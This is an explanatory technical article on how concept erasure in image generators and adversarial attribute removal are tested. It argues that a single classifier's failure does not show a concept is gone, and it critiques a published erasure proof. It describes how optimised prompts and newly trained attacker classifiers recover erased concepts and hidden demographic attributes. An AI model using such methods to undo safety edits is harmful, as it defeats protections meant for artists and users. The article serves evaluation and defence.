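# Testing Generative Models for Concept Leakage: Why One Classifier Is Not Enough

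## What concept leakage is and how one classifier is used to test for it

Concept leakage occurs when information about a concept is present somewhere a designer meant to keep it out. A concept is any property a person can name, such as "dog", Van Gogh's style, or the sex of a speaker. The information may be in a generative model's output, such as an image, or in the numbers the model computes on the way to an output. For example, a company may want its image service to stop imitating a living artist, and a photo editor works better if changing a person's glasses leaves the rest of the face alone. To check whether they have removed a concept, developers usually use a classifier, a program that assigns labels to its inputs. If the classifier no longer detects the concept, they often declare it gone.

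Suppose a company has an image generator that draws whatever a text prompt names, and its engineers remove the concept "dog" from it. To test the removal, they enter the prompt "an image of a dog" several hundred times and pass the pictures to a classifier, which finds no dogs.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) briefly retrained part of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model, without using any new pictures. They used a frozen copy of the original model to train the edited one to move its output away from what the original would have generated when given a concept's name. One of the ten object classes they erased was the English springer, a breed of spaniel. They generated 500 images from the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on the labelled photographs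 of ImageNet. The classifier's top guess was "English springer" for 92.5% of the images before the edit and 6.2% after it. Averaged over the ten classes, the figure fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. The paper describes the method as one that "directly removes the concept from the model's parameters". This is a claim about the inside of the model, but for objects the evidence was how often the classifier gave generated images the erased label.

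### The parts of the example

A generative model learns the patterns in a collection of examples and produces new examples that resemble them. A computer represents an image as an array of numbers, and the standard array is height × width × 3, with one value each for red, green and blue at each pixel (Lu, 2026, *Generative Models*). A 256 × 256 image is 196,608 numbers. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until an image remains.

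A generative model computes many vectors of numbers between its input and output, and each of these is a representation. A latent code is a representation that serves as a compact summary from which the model can build an output. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) describes a face editor made of two networks. An encoder compresses a 256-by-256 photograph into a latent code of 2,048 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the face from that code and a separate list of attributes, such as glasses or no glasses. The user adds glasses to a face by changing the list. This works only if the code carries no information about glasses. Otherwise, the decoder can use the information in the code instead of the list, and changing the list then has no effect.

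Lample and colleagues trained a discriminator to keep the attributes out of the code. The term goes back to *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), where the discriminator estimated whether a sample came from the real data or from the generator. Researchers studying leakage use the term more broadly, for any classifier that predicts whether a concept is present. A discriminator becomes an adversary when it is trained alongside a model that learns to make it fail. In the face editor, the discriminator learns to predict "glasses" from the latent code while the encoder learns to produce codes that make that prediction wrong. An attacker is a new classifier that is trained to recover the concept after the model is frozen.

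"Probe" is the broadest of these terms and covers any test that tries to extract a concept from a model's representations or outputs. The engineers' dog prompts also count as a mild probe.

### Four quantities

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a concept present with probability p, the entropy is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If half of all images contain a dog, whether the next image contains one has an entropy of 1 bit. If only one in ten does, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing "no dog" is right 90% of the time.

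Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Suppose half the images contain a dog, and one binary entry in the latent code is right about this for 90% of the images with dogs and 90% of those without. Knowing that entry reduces the entropy of "dog" from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Strictly speaking, leakage is defined in terms of mutual information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines it, for the models it studies, as mutual information in excess of what the true concepts would carry.

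Chance accuracy is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label without looking at the input. It is 50% when half the images contain dogs and 90% when one in ten does. In the second case, a classifier with 90% accuracy may have learned nothing from the input.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one with the lowest error that a given distribution allows. Suppose half of all images have a brown patch in one corner, and a dog appears in 80% of the images with the patch and 30% of those without it. Someone who sees only the patch does best by answering "dog" when it is there and "no dog" when it isn't, which is right 75% of the time. The best rule can be worked out in a toy case like this, but for real images or latent codes the Bayes-optimal classifier is nearly always unknown, and nobody supposes that ResNet-50 is it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that at the solution of their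 training game the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, like a coin toss, but their proof lets the discriminator be any function. An actual discriminator is one network of fixed size, and how far its failure bounds the mutual information depends on mathematical conditions.

The dog test also uses a different measure of success, a detection rate near zero rather than accuracy near chance. When a classifier predicts glasses from latent codes, the researcher can check its predictions against the true labels, and accuracy near chance counts as success at hiding the attribute. Newly generated pictures have no true labels unless a person goes through them, so the researcher has only the classifier's detections to rely on.

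### What "the concept is gone" can mean

The engineers' report that "dog" is gone can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own kind of test.

It may mean that dogs are absent from the outputs on the tested prompts. To check this, one generates many images from those prompts and has them judged by something whose error rate on such images is known. Even zero detections in 500 independent images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The 6.2% for English springers is not the share of pictures with a dog in them, because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its thousand labels, and a picture that the classifier labelled as some other spaniel would have counted as successful erasure. ResNet-50 recognised only 15.6% of the unedited model's cassette players, so the fall to 0.6% after erasure is weak evidence that they are gone. Gandikota and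 colleagues also showed cases where the edit removed a distinctive part, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes, but left the larger object. A classifier that relies on such parts will miss objects that a person would still recognise.

A much larger claim is that dogs are absent from all outputs, whatever the prompt and whatever random noise the generator starts from. A dog might still reappear with the prompt "A man throwing a stick in the park", "dachshund", or a string of nonsense. No finite list of prompts can establish the claim. The appropriate test is to use an optimiser to search for inputs that make dogs reappear. If it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran such searches in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* and recovered concepts that plain prompts had stopped producing.

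They also explain why people find the plain-prompt result convincing, although the same result would appear if the edit had merely redirected the word and left everything the model had learned about the concept in place. An ordinary diffusion model returns a coherent picture even when given a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk". So when an edited model given "image of a dog" returns a coherent picture of something else, it looks as though "dog" has become a meaningless string as well.

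The engineers might instead mean that "dog" is absent from a representation, such as the vectors at a particular layer. Pictures can't show whether this is true, so the test is to collect those vectors for inputs with and without dogs and train new classifiers to tell them apart, or to estimate the mutual information directly. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how language researchers use such classifiers and quotes studies that took low accuracy to mean the property was absent. One study added that the property might just not be encoded in a useful way. This caveat is needed because the score depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the model under study.

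A concept can be absent from a model's representation but present in its outputs, or the reverse. The face editor is designed so that the latent code carries nothing about glasses but the finished picture shows them, because the decoder gets them from the list. The reverse happens when a system blocks a concept with a filter. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a filter must be able to identify Spiderman to keep Spiderman from the user.

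Finally, "gone" may mean that the model cannot produce a dog even if someone gives it a half-finished picture of one, alters its internal activations or trains it a little further. Checking this requires a recovery test, usually with access to the model's internals. Testers also need to state a limit on the help they give, because enough further training can teach almost any image generator to draw dogs, including one that never saw any. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that the standard measurements show that the target is suppressed under the evaluated prompts, but not whether the edited model can generate it under other conditions.

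Probably no one can guarantee this last kind of absence. The strictest form of removal is to retrain a model from scratch on data without the unwanted material, and Bogen and colleagues argue that even this guarantees nothing about its outputs. A model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman may still draw something very similar, because generative models combine what they have learned into things they have not seen. They use "removal" for taking the information in particular training data out of a model, and "suppression" for limiting content in its outputs. They note that researchers mostly judge success at either by prompting the model and examining its outputs.

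If the model cannot produce a dog, then none of its outputs contain dogs, including those on the tested prompts. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. With their several hundred pictures, the engineers have tested only the weakest claim, that the outputs on the tested prompts contain no dogs.

### Why one classifier became the usual test

Researchers rely on a single classifier in three settings. In attribute separation, as in the face editor, they use it to check that a latent code does not reveal a property the user is meant to control separately. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a model pass its information through a set of named concepts, and here the classifier is used to check that each concept has the effect its name describes. In concept erasure, it is used to check that an edited generator has stopped producing the target concept.

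Researchers tend to rely on one classifier largely because it takes less work than human evaluation. Gandikota and colleagues had 55,000 pictures to score for their ten object classes, 500 per class from the original model and from each of ten edited ones. A pretrained classifier can score that many without any human labour. When they wanted human judgement on erased artistic styles, they collected about 2,200 responses, roughly 170 from each of 13 participants.

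A classifier also gives a single number, which makes it easy to compare methods in a table. Papers from 2026 still test this way. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) keeps the 2023 setup of 500 images per object, a single prompt template and ResNet-50, and reports 0.0% for the English springer. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) generates 200 images from "a photo of the {erased class}", labels them with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and treats lower accuracy as more effective erasure. For fictional characters and similar concepts, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) asks a model that takes both images and text whether the image contains the object, yes or no. It tests nudity more thoroughly, adding two attacks that optimise the prompt.

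Often, researchers also already have a classifier. Adversarial training produces a discriminator trained to detect the concept, and reporting that it fails takes no extra work. But the encoder was trained to make that discriminator fail. Other projects already have a classifier trained on real data. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, required their concept classifiers to reach at least 98% accuracy on held-out real images before using them to judge generated ones. This is a sensible precaution, though accuracy on real images does not guarantee accuracy on the odd, half-formed images a generator can produce.

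A single classifier is still a reasonable first test. If it finds dogs and a look at the pictures confirms them, the engineers know that the removal failed and can stop there. If it finds none, the removal may have worked, or the engineers may have used the wrong classifier or prompts, or looked in the wrong place.

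## What a classifier's failure proves mathematically

The engineers who edited "dog" out of their image generator have a classifier that finds no dogs. To work out how much leakage this rules out, they need formulas that relate a classifier's error rate to mutual information. These are simplest when both kinds of prompt are equally likely. Suppose the engineers generate equal numbers of pictures from prompts that name a dog and prompts that don't, shuffle them, and train a classifier to guess which kind of prompt produced each picture. Let C be 1 if the prompt names a dog and 0 if it doesn't, let X be the picture, and let e be the share of new pictures the classifier gets wrong. C has an entropy of 1 bit, so the leakage I(C;X) is between 0 and 1 bit. The same formulas apply to the face editor, with "glasses" as C and the latent code as X.

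### A floor from any classifier, a ceiling only from the best one

In this game the leakage is I(C;X) = 1 − H(C|X), where H(C|X) is the uncertainty about C that remains once someone has seen the picture. Any classifier puts a limit on the remaining uncertainty. Someone who has the classifier's guess needs only one more fact to know C, which is whether the guess is wrong. If h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, at most h(e) bits of uncertainty remain after the guess. The classifier made its guess from the picture alone, so no more than that can remain after the picture. It follows that

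I(C;X) ≥ 1 − h(e).

This is the two-class case of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It holds for every classifier, however crude.

A limit in the other direction requires the Bayes-optimal classifier. Let p be the probability that C = 1 given a particular picture. The optimal classifier picks the likelier answer, so it is wrong on that picture with probability min(p, 1 − p), while the uncertainty left is h(p). The curve h(p) never falls below 2 min(p, 1 − p), and the two are equal only when p is 0, ½ or 1. Averaging both over all pictures gives H(C|X) ≥ 2e*, where e* is the optimal classifier's error, and therefore

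I(C;X) ≤ 1 − 2e*.

The key inequality comes from *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970), which halved an earlier bound by Rényi. The paper writes it as P(e) ≤ I/2, where I is the remaining uncertainty H(C|X), not mutual information as readers today might assume. It also extends the inequality to any finite number of classes, where the ceiling on mutual information becomes H(C) − 2e*.

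| Accuracy | Leakage is at least (any classifier) | Leakage is at most (only if no classifier could do better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 56% | 0.010 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A trained classifier's error e is at least e*, and the tester usually doesn't know how much larger it is. Putting e into the second formula gives 1 − 2e, which is no greater than the true ceiling and may be far below the true leakage. For a classifier at 50% accuracy, the result is 0 bits, even if the pictures reveal C completely and the classifier failed to learn the pattern. A trained classifier therefore gives only a floor on the leakage. At 50% accuracy that floor is zero, which the engineers already knew because leakage can't be negative.

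Both formulas also depend on the even odds. Suppose only one prompt in ten names a dog, and that half of the pictures raise the probability of a dog prompt to 20% while the other half rule it out. The best guess is always "no dog", so accuracy stays at the chance level of 90%, but the pictures carry 0.11 bits of information about whether the prompt names a dog. When a concept is unbalanced, even the Bayes-optimal classifier can be at chance while information leaks.

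### What 56% accuracy can mean

Suppose the classifier is right 56% of the time, and assume for now that no classifier could do better. The leakage is then between 0.010 and 0.12 bits, and it can equal either value.

At the low end, every picture has the same faint trace, perhaps a slight shift in colour, which makes one answer 56% likely and the other 44%. The leakage is 0.010 bits.

At the high end, 12% of the pictures show for certain whether the prompt was a dog prompt, and the rest give no information about it. Half of that 12% show an unmistakable dog, which this model draws only for dog prompts, and the other half show something it draws only for other prompts. The classifier is right on all of the 12% and on half of the remaining 88%, so its accuracy is again 56%, but the leakage is now 0.12 bits.

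In a more realistic case between these, 12% of the pictures from dog prompts show a dog, and all the other pictures give no clue to which prompt was used. The best accuracy is still 56%, and the leakage is 0.063 bits.

A classifier's accuracy doesn't distinguish a faint statistical trace of a style from open imitation in one picture out of eight, but its confidence does. The difference matters a great deal to an artist who wants the style gone. Hellman and Raviv also analysed classifiers that may decline to answer when they are unsure. If the optimal classifier had to be at least 90% sure before answering, it would never answer when there was only a faint trace. With open imitation, it would answer for 12% of the pictures and always be right.

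Faint traces also add up across pictures. Suppose someone generates 100 pictures from one prompt, with independent noise, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's guesses. On average 56 guesses are right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only when the count falls more than one standard deviation below average, so the vote is right about 89% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the 100 pictures together carry at least 0.49 bits about the prompt, although each carries only 0.010 alone. With about 370 pictures, the vote would be right 99% of the time.

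In the outright case, looking for a revealing picture works better than voting. The chance that none of the 100 is revealing is 0.88 to the hundredth power, or about three in a million. Hellman and Raviv show more generally that the error of the best decision falls exponentially with the number of independent observations. Each additional picture multiplies this error by about 0.993 for the faint trace and 0.88 for the outright one, so two leaks with the same accuracy on single pictures can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect once someone pools the pictures.

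Pooling works only if the errors are independent given the prompt. If the classifier is always right for 56% of prompts and always wrong for the other 44%, 100 pictures from one prompt are no better than one. A tester who reports accuracy per picture should also say how many pictures an outsider could collect from the same source.

### Information that a family of classifiers can use

So far we have assumed that the 56% classifier is the best possible one. In practice, a tester tries one kind of classifier, perhaps logistic regression or a neural network of a certain size, and the result depends on that choice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the kind of classifier used.

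They consider predictors that output probabilities, and they score them by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. An output of ½ costs 1 bit. Giving 90% to the right answer costs 0.15 bits, and giving 90% to the wrong one costs 3.3. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(C|X) is the lowest average log loss that members of V can reach when they receive X, and H_V(C) is the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

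I_V(X→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|X).

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller but can still express any constant guess, the quantity is at most the mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that it is never negative and that it is zero whenever X and C are independent, but it can also be zero when X and C are dependent.

The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose a latent code has two binary entries, a and b, set by independent fair coin flips, and the concept is present exactly when they differ. The two entries together determine whether the concept is present, so the leakage is 1 bit, but either entry alone gives no information about it.

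Logistic regression multiplies each entry by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. Its average log loss is a convex function of the weights and the constant, so any point with zero slope is a minimum. When the weights and the constant are all zero, the output is ½ for every code. The slope with respect to the weight on a is then proportional to the sum of (½ − C) over the codes with a = 1. There are two such codes, one with the concept and one without, so their terms cancel. The slope for the weight on b is zero for the same reason, and the slope for the constant is zero because the concept is present in two of the four codes. The best logistic regression therefore outputs ½ for every code, which gives a log loss of 1 bit and zero usable information.

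A network with two hidden units is always right. The first unit switches on when a + b is at least 1, the second when a + b is at least 2, and the output is the first minus the second. For a family that includes this network, the usable information is the full 1 bit.

A linear rule can detect a concept that logistic regression misses, which matters for later results on linear erasure. The hand-set threshold "concept present if a + b is at least 1" gets three of the four codes right, and by Fano's inequality, 75% accuracy proves a leak of 0.19 bits. Yet the best logistic regression found nothing. The two results are compatible because the first measures accuracy and the second measures log loss. A logistic regression that leans towards this rule gives its most confident "yes" to the code (1, 1), which is the one it gets wrong, and the added loss on that code exceeds the reduction on the other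 three. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses, for one proof, a family of predictors that may output only two fixed probabilities, and with such a family the same rule does count as usable information. A tester who reports that "no linear classifier" found the concept therefore has to say which loss the classifier minimised.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give an example of how a later processing step can expose such a concept. They place a cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane, in an XOR-like pattern that a linear model cannot use to predict the concept. But a linear classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant, which determines the concept. Processing can never increase mutual information, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, but it can increase usable information.

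Xu and colleagues illustrate the same point with encryption. Intercepted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. But until someone decrypts them, ordinary language-processing programs can use almost none of that information. So the gap between the information present and what a classifier can use isn't limited to linear models, and even a large network can fail completely on data that determine the answer.

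The main practical advantage of V-information is that testers can estimate it from samples. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family isn't too complex and the predicted log-probabilities are bounded, the estimate is close to the true value with high probability. The gap typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. A tester can therefore support a claim such as "logistic regression can use at most this many bits", but that limit doesn't apply to any larger family.

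### Why the Bayes error stays unknown

Only e* gives an upper bound on the leakage itself, so the natural next step is to estimate it. Some methods produce estimates that approach e* for every distribution as the sample grows, but nobody can say in advance how large the sample must be.

Suppose a model has a trillion equally likely latent codes. In one version of the model, a single coin toss for each code permanently fixes its concept. The code then determines the concept, so e* is 0 and the leakage is 1 bit. In another version, a fresh coin toss decides the concept every time a code appears, so e* is ½ and nothing leaks. In 1,000 labelled samples from either version, the chance that any code appears twice is about one in two million. Without a repeat, both versions produce the same kind of data, a list of different codes with random labels, so no calculation can identify which version the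 samples came from.

The face editor's latent code has 2,048 entries. Even if each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible codes, which is far more than a trillion. Real encoders are surely less arbitrary than a trillion coin tosses, and similar faces tend to get similar codes, but this is an assumption about the encoder. Adversarial training weakens the assumption because it rewards the encoder for storing the concept in whatever form the discriminator fails to detect.

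The example has a fixed sample size, but increasing the sample size doesn't guarantee any rate of improvement that holds for every distribution. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved this in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*. For any method of estimating the Bayes error and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's expected error is at least as large as the corresponding number in the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Without some further condition on the distribution, a tester can't promise an estimate within 0.01 after a billion samples, or after any other number.

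Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe a related limit on training. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines in a plane, since no line can produce the XOR labelling of four points. If a family has infinite VC dimension, then for every sample size and every training method there is a distribution on which some member of the family makes no errors, but the trained classifier's expected error stays above a fixed constant. Enlarging the family until it must contain the optimal classifier therefore removes any guarantee that training will find it.

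It helps to assume that the two classes have sufficiently smooth densities. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) presents an estimator of the Bayes error that converges at a known rate under this assumption. With N samples in d dimensions, its mean squared error shrinks as N^(−2γ/(γ + d)), where γ measures the smoothness. With γ = 1 and ten dimensions, halving the mean squared error takes about 45 times as much data. With 2,048 dimensions, that factor has more than 300 digits. Real codes probably vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, which would make the task easier, but a tester who relies on this has to defend it as another assumption.

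### Discriminators of finite size

The discriminator in adversarial training has a further limit that more data cannot fix. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) studied what follows when the discriminator is a network with p parameters rather than an arbitrary function.

A finite list of random samples from a distribution can be nearly indistinguishable from the full distribution to every discriminator of a given size. For one fixed discriminator, the average score over a long list is very close to the average over the whole distribution, and the probability of a gap larger than ε falls exponentially as the list grows. A network with p parameters can behave in only a limited number of noticeably different ways, so roughly p/ε² samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the gap below ε for all discriminators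 of that size at once.

This means a model can reveal almost perfectly whether a prompt asked for a dog and still pass the classifier test. Suppose the edited generator draws fresh pictures from its full range for ordinary prompts, but for dog prompts picks from a fixed list of such pictures. With ε = 0.02 and a list of a few billion pictures, a discriminator with one million parameters can be right at most 51% of the time. But someone with a copy of the list can identify the kind of prompt almost perfectly by checking whether the picture is on it, so the leakage is essentially 1 bit. Training the discriminator on more pictures wouldn't change this, because its size limits its accuracy.

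This proves that such a distribution exists, not that training will reach one. Arora and colleagues do give some reason to expect discriminators to fail often. They prove that a large enough mixture of generator networks can hold a discriminator of bounded size close to one half, whatever the target distribution. They also cite a follow-up experiment by Arora and Zhang confirming that standard training does not ensure diverse outputs.

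*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) explains that two distributions must be the same if every discriminator in a sufficiently rich set fails to tell them apart, giving both exactly the same average score. The set is rich enough if weighted sums of its members can approximate any bounded continuous function. A test with one classifier doesn't meet this condition, because it shows only that a single discriminator approximately fails. Using a rich set also has a drawback, since the paper's guarantee that results on a sample carry over to the full distribution requires the set to be small.

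### A claimed proof of erasure

Some researchers argue that a discriminator's failure can put an upper bound on leakage. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) present SCORE, an erasure method that edits an image generator while a discriminator tries to distinguish pictures made from concept prompts from those made from neutral ones. Their C is the same as the one used here, and they say their method gives "provable erasure guarantees".

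One of their theorems is sound. If C is balanced and the Bayes-optimal discriminator does no better than chance, then I(C;X) = 0. This also follows from Hellman and Raviv's upper bound on I(C;X), which is zero when the Bayes error e* is ½. This result applies to the distribution of prompts in the test.

Their bound for imperfect erasure is wrong. They start correctly from Fano's inequality, H(C|X) ≤ h(e*). Leakage is 1 bit minus H(C|X), so it is at least 1 − h(e*), but they write that it is at most 1 − h(e*). A further slip leads to their stated result, that leakage is at most log(1/(1 − 2e*)). They add that leakage vanishes as the error approaches one half, but their formula grows without limit there. At 56% accuracy it allows 3.1 bits of leakage, although the concept has only 1 bit to leak. When the discriminator is never wrong, the formula gives a maximum of 0 bits, but the true leakage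 is 1 bit. At 90% accuracy it gives a maximum of 0.32 bits, but Fano's inequality implies at least 0.53. Replacing the formula with 1 − 2e* would repair the theorem, and leakage would then vanish as e* approaches one half, as they claim.

Even then, Fu and colleagues would need e*, which they try to get from a trained discriminator. They state a sampling theorem in which the error measured on n samples is close to the Bayes error, with a gap that depends on n and the VC dimension of the discriminators. But results of this kind relate the measured error to what that family of discriminators can achieve in general, not to the Bayes error, which may require a classifier outside the family. In the XOR example, the best linear threshold misclassifies one code in four and the Bayes-optimal classifier misclassifies none, and more data can't reduce that difference. So Fu and colleagues' conclusion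 that a measured error near one half implies negligible leakage doesn't follow.

XOR also refutes two of the paper's theorems about combining concepts. According to the first, an output that is independent of "dog" stays independent of it once an unrelated concept, such as Van Gogh's style, is fixed. Imagine a model that draws a dog when the prompt names either a dog or Van Gogh but not both. Suppose each appears independently in half the prompts and the pictures differ in no other way. Half the pictures then contain a dog whether or not the prompt names one, so I(C;X) = 0. Among the Van Gogh prompts, however, a dog appears exactly when the prompt doesn't name one. Under the second theorem, the total leakage of separate concepts is the sum of their individual leakages, so it is zero if each of them is zero. In this example the total is 1 bit, although "dog" and "Van Gogh" each have zero leakage.

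Fu and colleagues also claim that independence on one set of prompts extends to any adversarial prompt. Their proof treats C as the model's only input, but a model's output depends on the whole prompt. A model that draws the same landscapes for "dog" and for every neutral prompt in the test may still draw a dog for "dachshund". They acknowledge in their limitations that new paraphrases or composite prompts "may still elicit traces of erased concepts". In their test of adversarial rephrasing, 2.3% of attempts succeeded.

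The most basic problem is that pictures can be independent of the prompt and still contain dogs. Independence requires only that pictures have the same distribution whether or not the prompt contains the concept, so a model that draws a dog for every prompt satisfies it perfectly. Conversely, a model that returns a blank grey square for dog prompts and normal dog-free pictures for all others never draws a dog, yet its pictures leak the full 1 bit about the prompt. Independence is the right goal for the face editor's latent code, but for an edited generator it is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the concept out of the pictures.

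Fu and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring whether the erased concept is absent. A separate detector found the concept 0.4% of the time with their method and 15.2% of the time with Gandikota and colleagues' 2023 method. The lower rate may well reflect better suppression on the tested prompts, but the experiments don't test the independence that the theorems are about.

Redefining C to mark whether the picture itself contains a dog doesn't remove the difficulty. The picture then determines C, so their mutual information equals the entropy of C, which is zero if none of the pictures contains a dog or if all of them do.

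## New classifiers trained after adversarial removal

In adversarial removal, as in the face editor, developers train an encoder so that a classifier, called the adversary, cannot detect the concept in the encoder's output. The adversary's accuracy is usually near chance by the end of training. A stricter test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. Since 2018, researchers have run this test on tweets, census records, faces and gene-expression data, and the attacker has usually detected the concept.

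### How adversarial removal works

In Lample and colleagues' face editor, an encoder turns a photograph x into a code E(x), and a decoder rebuilds the picture, D(E(x), y), from that code and the attribute list y. Each training step makes two updates.

One update changes only the discriminator. Its loss is −log P(y|E(x)), where P(y|E(x)) is the probability it gives to the photograph's true attributes. The other update holds the discriminator fixed and changes the encoder and decoder, whose loss is

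‖D(E(x), y) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − y|E(x)).

The first term is the squared difference between the rebuilt photograph and the original. The second falls as the discriminator gives more probability to the wrong attributes, such as "no glasses" for a face with glasses. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is large, the code loses other information too and the pictures blur. If it is small, changing the attribute list has little effect on the picture. Lample and colleagues raised λ slowly from zero over the first 500,000 iterations and found this schedule critical.

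Another common technique is gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced for a different purpose in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). To make a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic ones, work on another, such as real photographs, they trained an encoder whose output would not reveal which kind of image it came from. A neural network learns from gradients, which pass backwards from the loss and show how to change each weight to reduce it. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the encoder's output forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The same backward pass then changes the adversary's weights to reduce its loss and the encoder's weights to increase that loss.

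Flipped labels and gradient reversal train the encoder with gradients of different sizes. Let p be the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true value of a yes-or-no attribute. The size of the gradient with respect to the discriminator's log-odds is proportional to p with flipped labels and to 1 − p with gradient reversal. When p is 0.9, the gradient is therefore nine times as large with flipped labels.

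With either technique, the encoder's loss is lowest when the discriminator is confidently wrong, not when it is unsure. But a classifier that is always wrong about a yes-or-no attribute is as informative as one that is always right, since anyone can invert its answers. The method works in theory because a discriminator that adjusted perfectly to the current encoder would never do worse than a constant guess, so the encoder could at most reduce it to that level.

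Ganin and Lempitsky write that the classifier's loss indicates how far apart two distributions are, provided that the classifier is trained optimally. Lample and colleagues also define their ideal objective using the best possible discriminator for the current encoder. But they note that finding it at every update would be unreasonable, so they use the discriminator as it stands after one more gradient step.

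"Fader Networks" discards the discriminator after training. The paper chose between trained models by switching attributes and checking the finished pictures with a separate classifier. It also had people judge the pictures. After a switch, people saw the intended value in 97.1% of cases for smiles, 76.6% for glasses and 66.2% for the mouth. The failures could come from a code that still carried the old attribute, or from a decoder that draws glasses badly, for example. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to train a new classifier on the codes.

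### Attackers on encoded tweets

Elazar and Goldberg ran this test on text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Their encoder processed each tweet word by word and converted it into a vector, from which a small network predicted either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained an adversary, attached through a gradient reversal layer, to predict the author's race, gender or age group. The race labels were proxies that an earlier project had inferred from location and wording. Each setting had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that chance accuracy was 50%.

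They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, if no adversary was used | Attacker after adversarial removal | Attacker's lead over the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points |
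| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points |

In the sentiment and race case, the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker scored 56.0%. The attacker's lead is 5.0 points rather than 7.0, apparently because reversing the adversary's predictions would give 51.0%. On 10,000 balanced tweets, random guessing nearly always scores within about a point of 50%, so even 56.0% isn't luck. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 63.1% implies a leak of at least 0.05 bits.

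Adversarial training removed some information in all four cases, but the adversary's score was a poor guide to how much. In the gender case, the adversary scored within a point of chance, yet training against it had lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether overfitting explained the leakage. The encoder might have learned to remove the attributes completely from its representations of the training tweets, but not from those of new tweets. If so, an attacker trained and tested only on the training tweets should score 50%. Attackers trained on 90% of these tweets and tested on the other 10% scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attributes were still recoverable even from tweets used in the adversarial training. For sentiment and race, they also used 166,000 tweets that were not part of the adversarial training, and the attacker's accuracy rose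 from 56.0% to 59.7%.

The leak was also uneven across tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds and trained an attacker on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of these, or 82%. So although accuracy over all tweets was 56%, the author's race could be predicted fairly reliably from the vectors for some of them. Many of these tweets contained dialect spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". They also used rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to remove their association with one group.

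Several ways of strengthening the adversary gave uneven results. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 never helped with sentiment and race. For age, 500 units lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.3%, but with 5,000 units it reached 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. Tripling the adversary's weight raised the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race to 60.2%, and at five times the weight the encoder no longer learned to predict sentiment. Using several adversaries at once worked better. With two, the attacker's accuracy was 57.4%, and with five it fell to 54.8%, the lowest score for sentiment and race. With ten, the model could not learn the main task. Each setting has a single score, so some of this unevenness may come from variation between training runs.

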